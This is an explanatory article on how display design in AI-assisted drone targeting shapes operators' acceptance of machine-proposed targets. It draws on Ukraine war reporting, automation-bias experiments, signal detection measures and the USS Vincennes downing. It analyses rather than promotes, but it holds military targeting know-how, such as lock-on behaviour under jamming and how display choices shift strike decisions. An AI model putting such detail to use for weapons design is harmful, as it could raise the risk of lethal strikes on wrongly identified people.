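# How display design affects whether weapon operators accept machine-proposed targets

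## From a detected object to an approved target

Some armed drones and other targeting systems run software that searches a camera image for vehicles, people or guns and marks what it finds on a screen. A human operator looks at the marks and approves one or none of them for attack. Anything the software offers for selection is a candidate. If the software recommends one candidate, that candidate is its proposal.

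Display design covers how many of the software's candidate targets appear, in which colours, with what numbers beside them, and what the operator has to do before an attack can start. It matters because the software makes mistakes and the operator has to catch them. An operator can err by approving a mistaken proposal (a wrong acceptance) or by refusing a correct one (a wrong rejection).

The war between Russia and Ukraine has moved such displays from test ranges to the front. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), that neither army was using AI-enabled drones at scale. But in April 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, the German outlet BILD reported that Ukraine's Azov corps was using such drones to hit Russian trucks up to 65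 kilometres inside Russian-held territory. Three months later, Trench Art ran an article headlined *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins with a camera image. The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying an explosive charge, which a pilot steers using live video from its nose. Most of the cameras are cheap, and according to the Institute for the Study of War, one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

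The image then goes to a detector, a neural network trained on large numbers of labelled pictures. For each video frame, it produces a list of rectangles, each with a class such as "tank" or "person" and a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the class is to be correct. The display shows a rectangle as a target box only if its score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold marks more real objects but also produces more false boxes, so the designer who sets it influences which objects the operator considers as targets.

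Much of Ukraine's software builds on free detectors such as YOLOv8, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. ZIR, an add-on module for FPV drones, recognises seven types of target, including infantry, tanks and artillery, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system*, which cites the Ukrainian military outlet Militarnyi. Kate Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a human but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The operator therefore has to determine whether a person in a target box is a Russian soldier, a Ukrainian soldier or a civilian, and the lawfulness of the attack depends on the answer.

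The operator next selects an object and locks on to it, after which the weapon follows the object by itself. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. The pilot moved a square white cursor over a black car, and a window in the corner of the screen opened with a steadied close-up of it. When the pilot selected "pixel lock", the word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner and thin cross-hairs settled on the car. The pilot then took their hands off the controller, and the drone dived on its own until the pilot took back control just short of the windshield.

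Lock-on exists because a drone's video link tends to fail as the drone nears its target. Jammers are often on or near the target, and a drone that descends among trees and buildings loses its line of sight to the pilot, as The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* explains. The simplest remedy is an autopilot that holds the last course, which works against stationary targets. A drone with true lock-on keeps correcting its flight towards the object, so it can also hit a moving one. In a strike that the Times observed, a Ukrainian pilot flipped a switch to release a Bumblebee drone at a building, and the drone hit the building despite losing its signal on the way down.

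The operator can abort the attack only while the link holds, so a wrong acceptance can't be reversed once the link fails. Operators also now commit the drone from further away, as Underdog's lock-on range grew from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. If cheap cameras still perform poorly at 500 metres, an operator may have to commit the drone before the picture shows enough to check the target. Display design can't prevent every failure, though. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris.

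### Software that follows and software that proposes

News reports tend to call all of this "AI targeting", which hides a difference that matters to the operator, between software that follows a target and software that proposes one. Underdog follows a target that the pilot has chosen. The pilot finds the car, puts the cursor on it and decides that it is worth attacking, and the software does the flying. The Kyiv Independent compares this kind of "last-mile targeting" to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera, and notes that the pilot can click on anything on the screen. The software does not identify the object or propose it as a target, so the pilot has no proposal to accept or reject.

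Other software proposes targets for the operator to choose from. In April 2024 the Wild Hornets, a group of Ukrainian volunteer engineers, published footage of an FPV drone with such software. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* describes the display. In a mode labelled PREPARE, the software marked people's silhouettes in the same green, so the colour did not favour one candidate over another. The cross-hairs moved onto one person, the mode changed to TRACKING, and that silhouette turned red. Militarnyi guessed that a human performed the lock-on, and the Wild Hornets confirmed this in an update included in Euromaidan Press' *They evolve*. The software identifies vehicles and infantry, and the operator selects one with a button on the remote control.

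A second display appears in the Azov corps's strike videos from the area of Dobropillia, near Pokrovsk, which BILD analysed in December 2025. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* relays the analysis. Green boxes surrounded potential targets and purple boxes surrounded "pre-recognized" ones. When the operator approved an attack with the cursor, the target turned red. The software could follow several objects at once, and the operator could set priorities among them. BILD concluded that a human makes the final decision while the system helps to structure the video feed. That is fair, but structuring the feed could also influence the decision. The two colours sort the candidates into groups before the operator approves a target, and the account does not give the criteria for a purple box.

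Colour alone does not show which kind of software is at work. In the Wild Hornets footage, green meant that the software had found a person. When a reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched a test by The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian manufacturer, a green marker also turned red, but it was in the centre of the screen and changed when the operator locked onto a car.

The difference between following a target and proposing one grows with distance. Martyshchenko, in a Radio Svoboda report of October 2026, quotes an enthusiast for the newer systems as saying that the operator may not even see a target that the AI has already detected from a kilometre away and marked with a little square. An operator in that position has little besides the square on which to base a decision.

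### How much the machine decides

Engineers describe such arrangements with a ten-step scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The first six steps keep a human decision, or at least the chance of one, ahead of the action. For targeting they read roughly as follows:

1. The software gives no help, and the operator finds and chooses the target alone.
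2. The software shows all the options.
3. The software narrows the options down to a few.
4. The software suggests one.
5. The software carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
6. The software allows the operator a limited time for a veto, then carries out its suggestion.

From level 7 upwards the machine acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports to people afterwards.

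In choosing a target, a pilot with Underdog works at level 1, no matter how much of the flying the software does later. The Wild Hornets display is close to level 2, although the detector's threshold has already removed some objects. The screen may look the same at levels 5 and 6, with one object highlighted and a button beside it, but the default differs. If a distracted operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

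The scale is rough because it combines how many candidates the operator sees with what the operator must do about them, and a designer can vary these separately. For example, a display could highlight a single proposal and still require a good deal of work from the operator before lock-on.

Display design matters only for weapons that need an operator's approval to strike a target. Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal, but some weapons in the war don't wait for approval. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition code in the drone's wreckage. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned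 that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, separates two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when an operator looks only inside the target boxes and misses an unmarked gun. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In targeting, an operator who approves a box around a tractor that the software has labelled a tank makes a commission error, and the result is a wrong acceptance.

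Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative, leads operators to wrongly reject proposed targets. A single mistake doesn't prove bias, since an operator with a blurred image and a usually reliable detector may reasonably follow the detector and will still sometimes be wrong. To show bias, an experimenter has to know what better information the operator had.

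In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published an experiment designed around that requirement. Eighty undergraduates, none recruited as pilots, performed simulated flight tasks. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six.

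| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | no directives given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Later writers often repeat these percentages, which also appear in Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) and agree with the averages in the NASA report. The report's discussion also gives the aided group's accuracy on the six silent events as 65%, but the average of 2.44 misses implies 59%, and only 59% fits the group's total. The students obeyed 65% of the wrong directives, even though an instrument on the same screen contradicted them. That figure has no comparison group, because people without an aid cannot follow its advice.

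The last two rows of the table get much less attention. Over the whole session the aided students did better, because the aid's help on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the harm on the other 12. That balance depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious each error is. The simulator counted every event equally, but in an attack, accepting one wrong target may kill people, and accepting several correct ones cannot undo that.

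The students followed wrong directives even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Skitka's questionnaire showed that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka attributed the students' behaviour partly to a liking for short cuts. Aviation Today also describes a separate flight simulation in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then stated in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

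However, a drone operator may have no independent way to check the detector. The students could glance at instruments that were always right, but the operator sees the same grainy video that the detector has already processed.

A follow-up experiment in the NASA report tested a prompt on the display. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and half of them saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid. The prompt made no difference to omission or commission errors. Training helped somewhat. Students who had been taught about these errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instruction. Skitka does not report how many correct directives each group refused, so the trained students may have become better at spotting bad advice or just less willing to follow any advice.

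The designer of a targeting display can change the choice an operator faces, which a one-word reminder does not. The screen can highlight one proposal or show several candidates without ranking them. It can open with a candidate already selected, or let an attack proceed unless the operator vetoes it. It can also show a confidence score beside the target box. The software can require the operator to redraw the box, adjust it or give a reason for the attack before lock-on becomes available.

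## How to measure acceptance, and why less of it is not always better

Suppose a new display lowers the share of proposals that operators approve from 94% to 72%. The operators may have become better at catching the software's mistakes, or they may have started refusing good and bad proposals alike. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to know which proposals were right and sort the operators' answers into four outcomes: right proposals approved, right proposals refused, wrong proposals approved, and wrong proposals refused.

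| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is right | Valid target attacked | Valid target lost (wrong rejection) |
| Proposal is wrong | Wrong object attacked (wrong acceptance) | Mistake caught |

Two rates summarise the table. H is the share of right proposals that operators accept, and F is the share of wrong proposals that they accept. The overall acceptance rate is the average of H and F, weighted by how often the software is right and wrong. If the software is right nine times in ten and H stays the same, cutting F from 80% to 40% lowers the overall rate by only four percentage points.

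Researchers have not agreed on a correct overall acceptance rate, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026). One common test treats acceptance as excessive if people accept more often than the machine is right. But people can still decide badly when their acceptance rate matches the machine's accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. All their decisions are correct if they reject only wrong recommendations, but just 33.3% are correct if they reject only right ones.

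Many experiments measure only some of the ways people can respond to correct and incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance, or accepting incorrect advice, but only eight measured under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. At least five therefore measured over-reliance without under-reliance, although some studies used other measures of whether people took good advice.

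### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people tell valid targets from invalid ones and how readily they say yes. When an operator looks at a target box, the image gives a stronger or weaker impression that the box contains a valid target. Correct proposals give stronger impressions on average, but their impressions overlap with those from incorrect proposals, since a real tank under netting may look unconvincing and a tractor may look like a tank. The operator accepts a proposal if the impression exceeds some threshold.

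Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from right proposals and the average from wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but an experimenter can estimate both quantities from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

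c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means operators accept wrong proposals as readily as right ones. A negative c means they lean towards accepting, and a positive c means they lean towards refusing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same signs, but some authors leave out the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the meaning of c's sign.

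*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how to compute these quantities. In small experiments, the formulas fail when a participant accepts every right proposal or refuses every wrong one, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A common fix is to assume half an error, so that 25 acceptances out of 25 count as 24.5, or 98%.

The formulas also assume that operators' impressions of right and wrong proposals vary by the same amount. If they don't, a change in the threshold alone can look like a small change in d′. Experimenters can check the assumption by asking operators how sure they are of each answer, which gives H and F at several thresholds.

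### Three invented displays

Suppose software makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and operators respond to them as follows on three different displays. The acceptance rates are invented, and counts that include half an object are averages over many batches of 100.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted (H) | 95% | 80% | 75% |
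| Wrong proposals accepted (F) | 80% | 40% | 45% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.24 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| Objects wrongly attacked | 8 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Valid targets lost | 4.5 | 18 | 22.5 |
| Proposals accepted overall | 93.5% | 76% | 72% |

For display A, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(80%) is 0.84. d′ is their difference, 0.80, and c is the negative of their average, −1.24.

A manufacturer that replaced display A with display C could truthfully advertise 44% fewer wrong attacks, even though d′ is the same on both displays and operators are therefore no better at recognising a mistake. They accept fewer proposals with C, and lose about five valid targets for every wrong attack they avoid.

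Display B also makes operators more cautious than A does, but it improves their discrimination as well. It leads to fewer wrong attacks and fewer lost targets than C, even though operators accept more proposals overall with B (76%) than with C (72%). The acceptance rates alone could therefore make C look slightly safer than B. The improvement among Skitka's trained students could resemble either B or C.

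Scoring operators by their number of correct decisions would also be misleading, because it weights a wrong attack and a lost target equally. Operators make 87.5 correct decisions out of 100 with A, 78 with B and 73 with C, but an operator who approved everything without looking would make 90.

### What each error costs

Suppose a wrong attack is K times as bad as a lost valid target. The total harm is 8K + 4.5 with display A and 4K + 18 with display B. These are equal when K is about 3.4, and B is better above that. If K is below 2.25, approving everything is better than using either A or B. C is worse than B at any K because it does worse on both errors.

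The same reasoning gives the best threshold for an operator whose sensitivity is fixed. The operator should accept a proposal when the expected harm of refusing it is greater than the expected harm of accepting it. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the best criterion is

c = (1/d′) × ln[K × (share of proposals that are wrong ÷ share that are right)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the neutral criterion of 0 is best only when K is 9. If K is 20 and d′ is 0.80, as with displays A and C, the best criterion is about 1. At that setting, operators accept only 8% of wrong proposals but also only 27% of right ones, and a commander might reasonably decide that the weapon isn't worth using. If a better display raised d′ to 2, the best criterion would still let through 8% of wrong proposals, but operators would accept 73% of right ones. Better discrimination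 makes caution much cheaper.

The detector's error rate matters as much as K. C causes less harm than A only if K is above about 0.6 when half the proposals are wrong, 5 when one in ten is wrong, and 57 when one in a hundred is wrong. A display that suits a poor detector could therefore do harm with a good one, and a detector's error rate may change with snow, a new camera or enemy decoys.

An experiment on displays can't determine K. Using a single value for K is also a simplification, because a drone that hits a pile of debris is wasted, while one that hits a family car kills civilians.

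### When operators should accept more

If the software is right more often than the operator, refusing its advice can make decisions worse. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

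For those averages, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they leaned towards refusing it. In one of the datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that people there could have improved their results considerably just by taking more of the advice.

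They also simulated a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. These tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. Overall accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people were given the advice directly. Discrimination hardly changed, so most of the gain came from siding with the AI more often.

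That is a gain when the AI is usually right and both errors are equally harmful. But accuracy fell by about 12 points in the cases where the AI was wrong, and for a weapon those cases could be the ones that kill the wrong people. The participants also had their own answer before they saw the AI's, which an operator looking at a distant target box may not have.

### The USS Vincennes

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with West Point cadets, cites a well-known military example of the danger of distrusting a machine. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that identification, but the official inquiry describes a different failure.

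On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, which was carrying about 290 people. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's Aegis system had recorded a steady climb and only a civilian transponder code. The crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

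The mistake began with a separate transponder read-out. A crew member selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the read-out kept receiving signals from near the airport instead of following the aircraft. It may have picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground. The crew member announced a possible F-14, and a colleague gave the airliner that label on the ship's large screen.

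Less than half a minute before the captain decided to fire, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was actually climbing at about 12,000 feet. The large screen could not show live altitude, which appeared only on smaller read-outs at individual consoles. The captain's air-defence officer had a read-out directly in front of him but passed on the report without checking it.

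The inquiry concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the system's data alone. More reliance on the machine might therefore have saved the passengers, since accepting a machine's output can be a reason to hold fire. However, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the report that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. It had not proposed "airliner", so the crew had no such proposal to reject. They misread accurate data, and a person had added the false label to the screen.

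The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, while General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

The U.S. Navy's later account, *The Fog of War*, explains the report differently. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old number to a U.S. Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet. The 1988 inquiry had instead suggested that stress distorted the crew's perception, or that someone confused range with altitude. If the Navy's later account is right, trusting the computer more would not have helped unless someone had noticed the change of number.

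The Vincennes incident is therefore good evidence for showing crews the right data, but weak evidence for getting them to accept more machine proposals. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, recommended an option to display altitude on the large screen. In signal detection theory, such a change is meant to raise d′, which here measures how well a crew can tell a climbing airliner from an attacking fighter.

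### What a test needs

Fogarty also recommended that some practice drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets. A test of a targeting display similarly needs wrong proposals planted by the experimenter. Combat records are a poor substitute, because it may be impossible to establish what an object was after a strike, and often nobody checks the proposals that operators refused. The planted mistakes also have to look like those the detector makes. If they are too obvious, operators will refuse them for reasons that would not apply in the field.

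The test then needs enough of them. To estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, the calculation is

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

so an experimenter needs about 384 wrong proposals. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the operators have to judge about 3,840 in total for each display.

Making half the proposals wrong would save time by reducing the total to 768. But operators who see that many mistakes will probably become more suspicious than they would be in the field, and the test would then underestimate wrong acceptances. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

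The figure of 384 also assumes independent answers, but answers from the same person are correlated. Some operators approve almost everything, for example, so their later answers add little information. If 24 operators each judge 16 wrong proposals, giving 384 answers, and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, the experimenter needs 2.5 times as many answers, or 960, for the same precision. Skitka's estimate that people followed 65% of wrong directives rests on 240 answers from 40 students, so it is fairly rough.

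A small experiment can reveal a large drop in wrong acceptances between displays but miss a modest one. Operators accept 80% of wrong proposals with display A and 40% with display B, so about 20 independent wrong proposals per display give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having the same chance of detecting the difference between B's 40% and C's 45% takes about 1,530 wrong proposals per display. If one proposal in ten is wrong, that requires about 15,300 proposals per display.

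Even a large test of this kind does not show whether a proposal changed anyone's mind, since an operator who accepts a correct proposal might have chosen the same target without it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. This order reveals who switched their answer, but it also makes people look at the evidence first, which a drone operator may not do when a target box is already on the screen. To leave the operator's task unchanged, an experimenter can show the same scenes without boxes to a separate group for comparison.

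## Marking a place, naming an object or advising an attack

H and F, the shares of right and wrong proposals that operators accept, are defined only when the software proposes something, and a target box isn't always a proposal. It can mean that something is there, that the object is a tank, or that the operator should attack it. These boxes may look alike, but they leave the operator with different amounts of work and can be wrong in different ways.

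| Meaning of the box | When it is wrong | What the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Something is here | The box surrounds a shadow or empty ground | What the object is, and whether to attack it |
| This is a tank | The object is a tractor | Whose tank it is, and whether to attack it |
| Attack this | An attack would be a mistake for any reason | Whether to agree |

A detector finds objects and assigns them classes, so it can support a mark or a label. It can't by itself support advice to attack a tank, because that advice also depends on facts the camera image may not show, such as whose tank it is, who is standing near it and what the operator's orders are.

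In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens similarly classified automated aids by the stage of work each takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response or carrying it out. Marking a place helps with gathering information, naming an object helps with analysis, and advising an attack helps with choosing a response. Researchers say that an aid has a higher degree of automation if it does more at one stage or extends to later stages.

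### How colour and wording change the meaning

A designer can change what a box means, without altering the detector, by changing which objects receive one. If the software boxes everything that moves, a box means little more than movement, but an operator who knows that it boxes only objects it has classified as tanks will read even an unlabelled box as "tank".

A written label makes the classification explicit, and the word chosen can imply more than what the object is. "Vehicle" and "tank" describe an object. "Hostile" adds a judgement about whose side it is on, and "target" implies that someone has already decided to attack it.

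Colour can do the same. Military maps usually show hostile forces in red and friendly forces in blue, so a red box may suggest an enemy even if the designer only wanted it to stand out. In the Wild Hornets footage and the Azov corps's videos, an object turned red only after the operator had selected it, so the colour showed the operator's choice. A red box that appeared before selection could look like advice. The purple boxes in the Azov videos are harder to interpret, because "pre-recognized" could mean that the software had classified an object or that someone had already judged it worth attacking.

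Even a status message can sound like an instruction. Underdog's red "ENGAGE" banner appears after the pilot selects "pixel lock", so it shows what the drone is about to do, but it's worded as a command. "LOCKED" would give the pilot much the same information without seeming to urge an attack.

### Adding advice to a mark

A mark that shows only a location can save time even if it is often wrong, because the operator can check the marked object and move on. Adding a "fire" or "no fire" cue that is wrong just as often could make the operator's decisions worse.

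Suppose an operator has to find one target among 20 objects and needs a second to check each. Without a mark, the search takes about ten seconds on average. If a mark is right half the time, the operator can check the marked object first and search the rest only if it is wrong, which takes about six seconds on average. But a choice between "fire" and "no fire" has only two answers. If both are equally common, an operator who follows advice that is right half the time does no better than one who ignores the image and tosses a coin.

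The time saved by an unreliable mark depends on the operator checking the marked object. An operator who skips the check will finish in one second but be wrong half the time.

Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990) tested aircraft identification with two kinds of aid, information about an aircraft's status and a recommendation about what to do. When the aid made mistakes, performance suffered less among people who had only the status information than among those who had a recommendation.

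*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) made the same comparison with pilots flying in icy conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but they require nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who misidentifies the problem can make it worse. Twenty-seven commercial pilots, in three groups of nine, flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, another had a status display showing where the ice was, and the third had a command display recommending a response. The aid was right 70% of the time. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes, which gave pilots a way to notice when the aid was wrong.

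Pilots did better with accurate information from either display than with no aid, but worse with inaccurate information, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Stall frequency was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Most of the harm came from pilots following the display even though the shaking contradicted it.

The status display therefore did less harm when it was wrong, but it still did some. The overall stall frequencies don't separate the two displays, so they can't show whether pilots with the status display were better at spotting errors or just relied on it less.

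Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. They also saw a case for command displays when a pilot must respond immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions. That exception is little help to the designer of a drone display, because an operator who is about to lose the video link has very little time but cannot undo a wrong attack.

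### A box around friend and enemy alike

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that comes closest, among these, to a decision to shoot. Forty male active-duty soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded a simulated entry point. In each trial, a virtual soldier walked towards them among civilians, starting about 50 or 100 metres away, and they had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot the soldier or let them pass. The experimenters blended the friendly and enemy patterns to varying degrees, so some uniforms were clear and others were almost impossible to tell apart.

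Each participant completed 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching soldier, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no mark. They made errors on 6.6% of the clear patterns, 12.2% of the moderately blended ones and 50% of the most blended ones, where they could only guess. Overall, they mistook 31% of friendly soldiers for enemies and 15% of enemies for friends. If "enemy" counts as a yes response, these rates give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.3, so the participants leaned towards shooting.

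Neither mark had a clear effect on these errors. After exclusions, the experiment had about 840 decisions for each display. If those decisions were independent, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points, but it could easily have missed a difference of two or three.

The target box appeared around friendly and enemy soldiers alike, and each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of receiving one. It therefore gave no hint about whom to shoot, and the participants had no advice to accept or reject. Gardony and colleagues found the result unsurprising for this reason, and it doesn't show that target boxes have no influence on decisions to shoot. Red boxes around supposed enemies and blue ones around supposed friends would have tested whether such advice affects those decisions.

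The marks didn't help participants notice the soldier sooner, perhaps because the soldier always appeared in one of four places. With the box, participants let the soldier come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres instead of 27.7 with no mark. Participants found the glow more frustrating than no mark, and several said it hurt their eyes. The experimenters suspect that it flickered.

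### When pointing amounts to an answer

A mark that shows only a place can still determine the whole decision if the operator is looking for one particular object. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues asked 56 students to study a picture of an object made of toy blocks, then find that object among 48 in a room. An augmented-reality headset gave them an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with the object highlighted, a picture of the object that stayed in view, or no help.

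The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the others. On those trials, the real object was missing from the room, and the arrow and the map marked a lookalike that stood in its place. The experimenters had warned these students that the cues might be wrong, and the students could answer that the object wasn't there.

With the arrow, participants answered correctly 89% of the time when the cue was right but only 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. When the cue was wrong, results with the map were almost the same as with the arrow.

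If all the errors on those trials were choices of the lookalike, d′ was about 0.1 and c about −1.2 for students with the arrow, who accepted almost everything it pointed to. On the same assumption, d′ was about 0.7 and c about −0.5 for students with the picture, so they were more cautious and better at telling the real object from the lookalike.

Averaged over right and wrong cues, students were still correct slightly more often with the arrow (about 76% of the time) than with the picture (74%), compared with 65% without help. But per 100 trials, wrong cues led to about 14.5 errors with the arrow and 9.5 with the picture. For a weapon, those five extra wrong selections could easily outweigh a small gain in overall accuracy and speed.

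The arrow and the soldiers' yellow box both showed where something was, but the arrow also identified the object, because the students knew they were looking for one particular thing. A box on a drone operator's screen could do the same if the operator has orders to find a certain truck and the software boxes only one truck.

The picture may instead have helped because students could compare it directly with the object in front of them, without relying on memory as students with the arrow had to. A targeting display might get some of the same benefit by showing a reference image of the expected vehicle beside the box.

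### What operators miss outside the boxes

A mark draws attention to one place and may draw it away from others, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) studied this effect with eight civilians and eight military personnel in a virtual-reality room. The participants searched hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a lock-on symbol when the target came into view.

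The scene sometimes also contained a nuclear device, which participants had been told to report before anything else. The arrow helped them find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the device. Expected targets were easier to detect than unexpected ones, regardless of their priority. Participants missed fewer unexpected targets when the lock-on symbol appeared over the object than when it stayed at a fixed place on the display. This result favours drawing a box around the object over pointing to it from elsewhere on the screen.

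The effect of marking targets also depends on how reliable the marks are. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated drone while searching for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. The cues again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) similarly found that when cues were only partly reliable, people detected more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object.

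An experienced operator who knows that the detector's boxes are often wrong may look around more, but will also get less help from them. Making the detector worse isn't much of a solution, since it would also produce more false boxes. More realistic images, however, made participants in Yeh and Wickens's experiment rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable.

Newer evidence for tunnelling is weaker. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments using a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. People searched for an ordinary target and a rarer, higher-priority target that was never cued. They showed only a trend towards missing the rarer target. Following wrong cues was a clearer problem, and it was slightly worse when one cue showed the general direction and another the exact place.

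The soldiers in Gardony's experiment also had to report a civilian appearing in a nearby window, and the marks did not clearly reduce how many they noticed. They reported 87.5% of these civilians overall. But they had reason to expect the civilian, who appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of four windows, and kept moving. The soft glow gave one cause for concern, because participants using it reported 90% of the civilians who appeared at a preset time but only 81% of those who appeared while they were looking at the approaching soldier.

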